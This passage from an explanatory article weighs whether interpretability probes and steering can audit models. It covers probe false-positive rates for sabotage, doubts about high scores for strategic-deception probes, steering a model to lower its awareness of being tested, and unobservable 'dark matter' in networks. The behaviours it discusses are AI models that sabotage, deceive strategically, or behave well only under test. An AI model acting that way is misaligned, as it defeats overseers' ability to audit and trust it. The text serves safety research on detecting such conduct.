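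The study's claims about using probes to audit a model before release are more cautious. According to the study, such audits require a better understanding of the different personas a model can adopt, and false positives may be a problem in real use. If only one action in 10,000 is sabotage, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises about 105 false alarms for every act of sabotage it detects.

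Skeptics question what the high scores mean. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* notes that probes for strategic deception with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 were not compared with vocabulary alone or a random direction. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether a probe detects deception or the language that accompanied it in the test. That uncertainty could be acceptable when deploying a probe on familiar inputs, but the two-premise argument requires resolving it.

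*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes choosing research by how much it helps with the most important problems in preparing for advanced AI. Its main example is work by Lindsey's team that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being in a test. This kind of experiment needs a vector that reduces that awareness, not a complete account of how the model represents tests. But if another representation of being in a test remained active, good behavior under steering would be weaker evidence that the model behaves well in real use.

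If several mechanisms can produce a behavior, establishing necessity requires listing them all, and researchers also disagree about whether that is possible. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If so, a harmful mechanism could exist in a part that nobody can examine.

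Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is more optimistic. In October 2026 he argued that most neurons in large language models each represent one central concept, and that earlier researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important progress but not evidence that researchers will soon solve interpretability. Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron with a clear meaning need not represent harm, because a model could use the same neurons to explain how to pick a lock and how to repair one.
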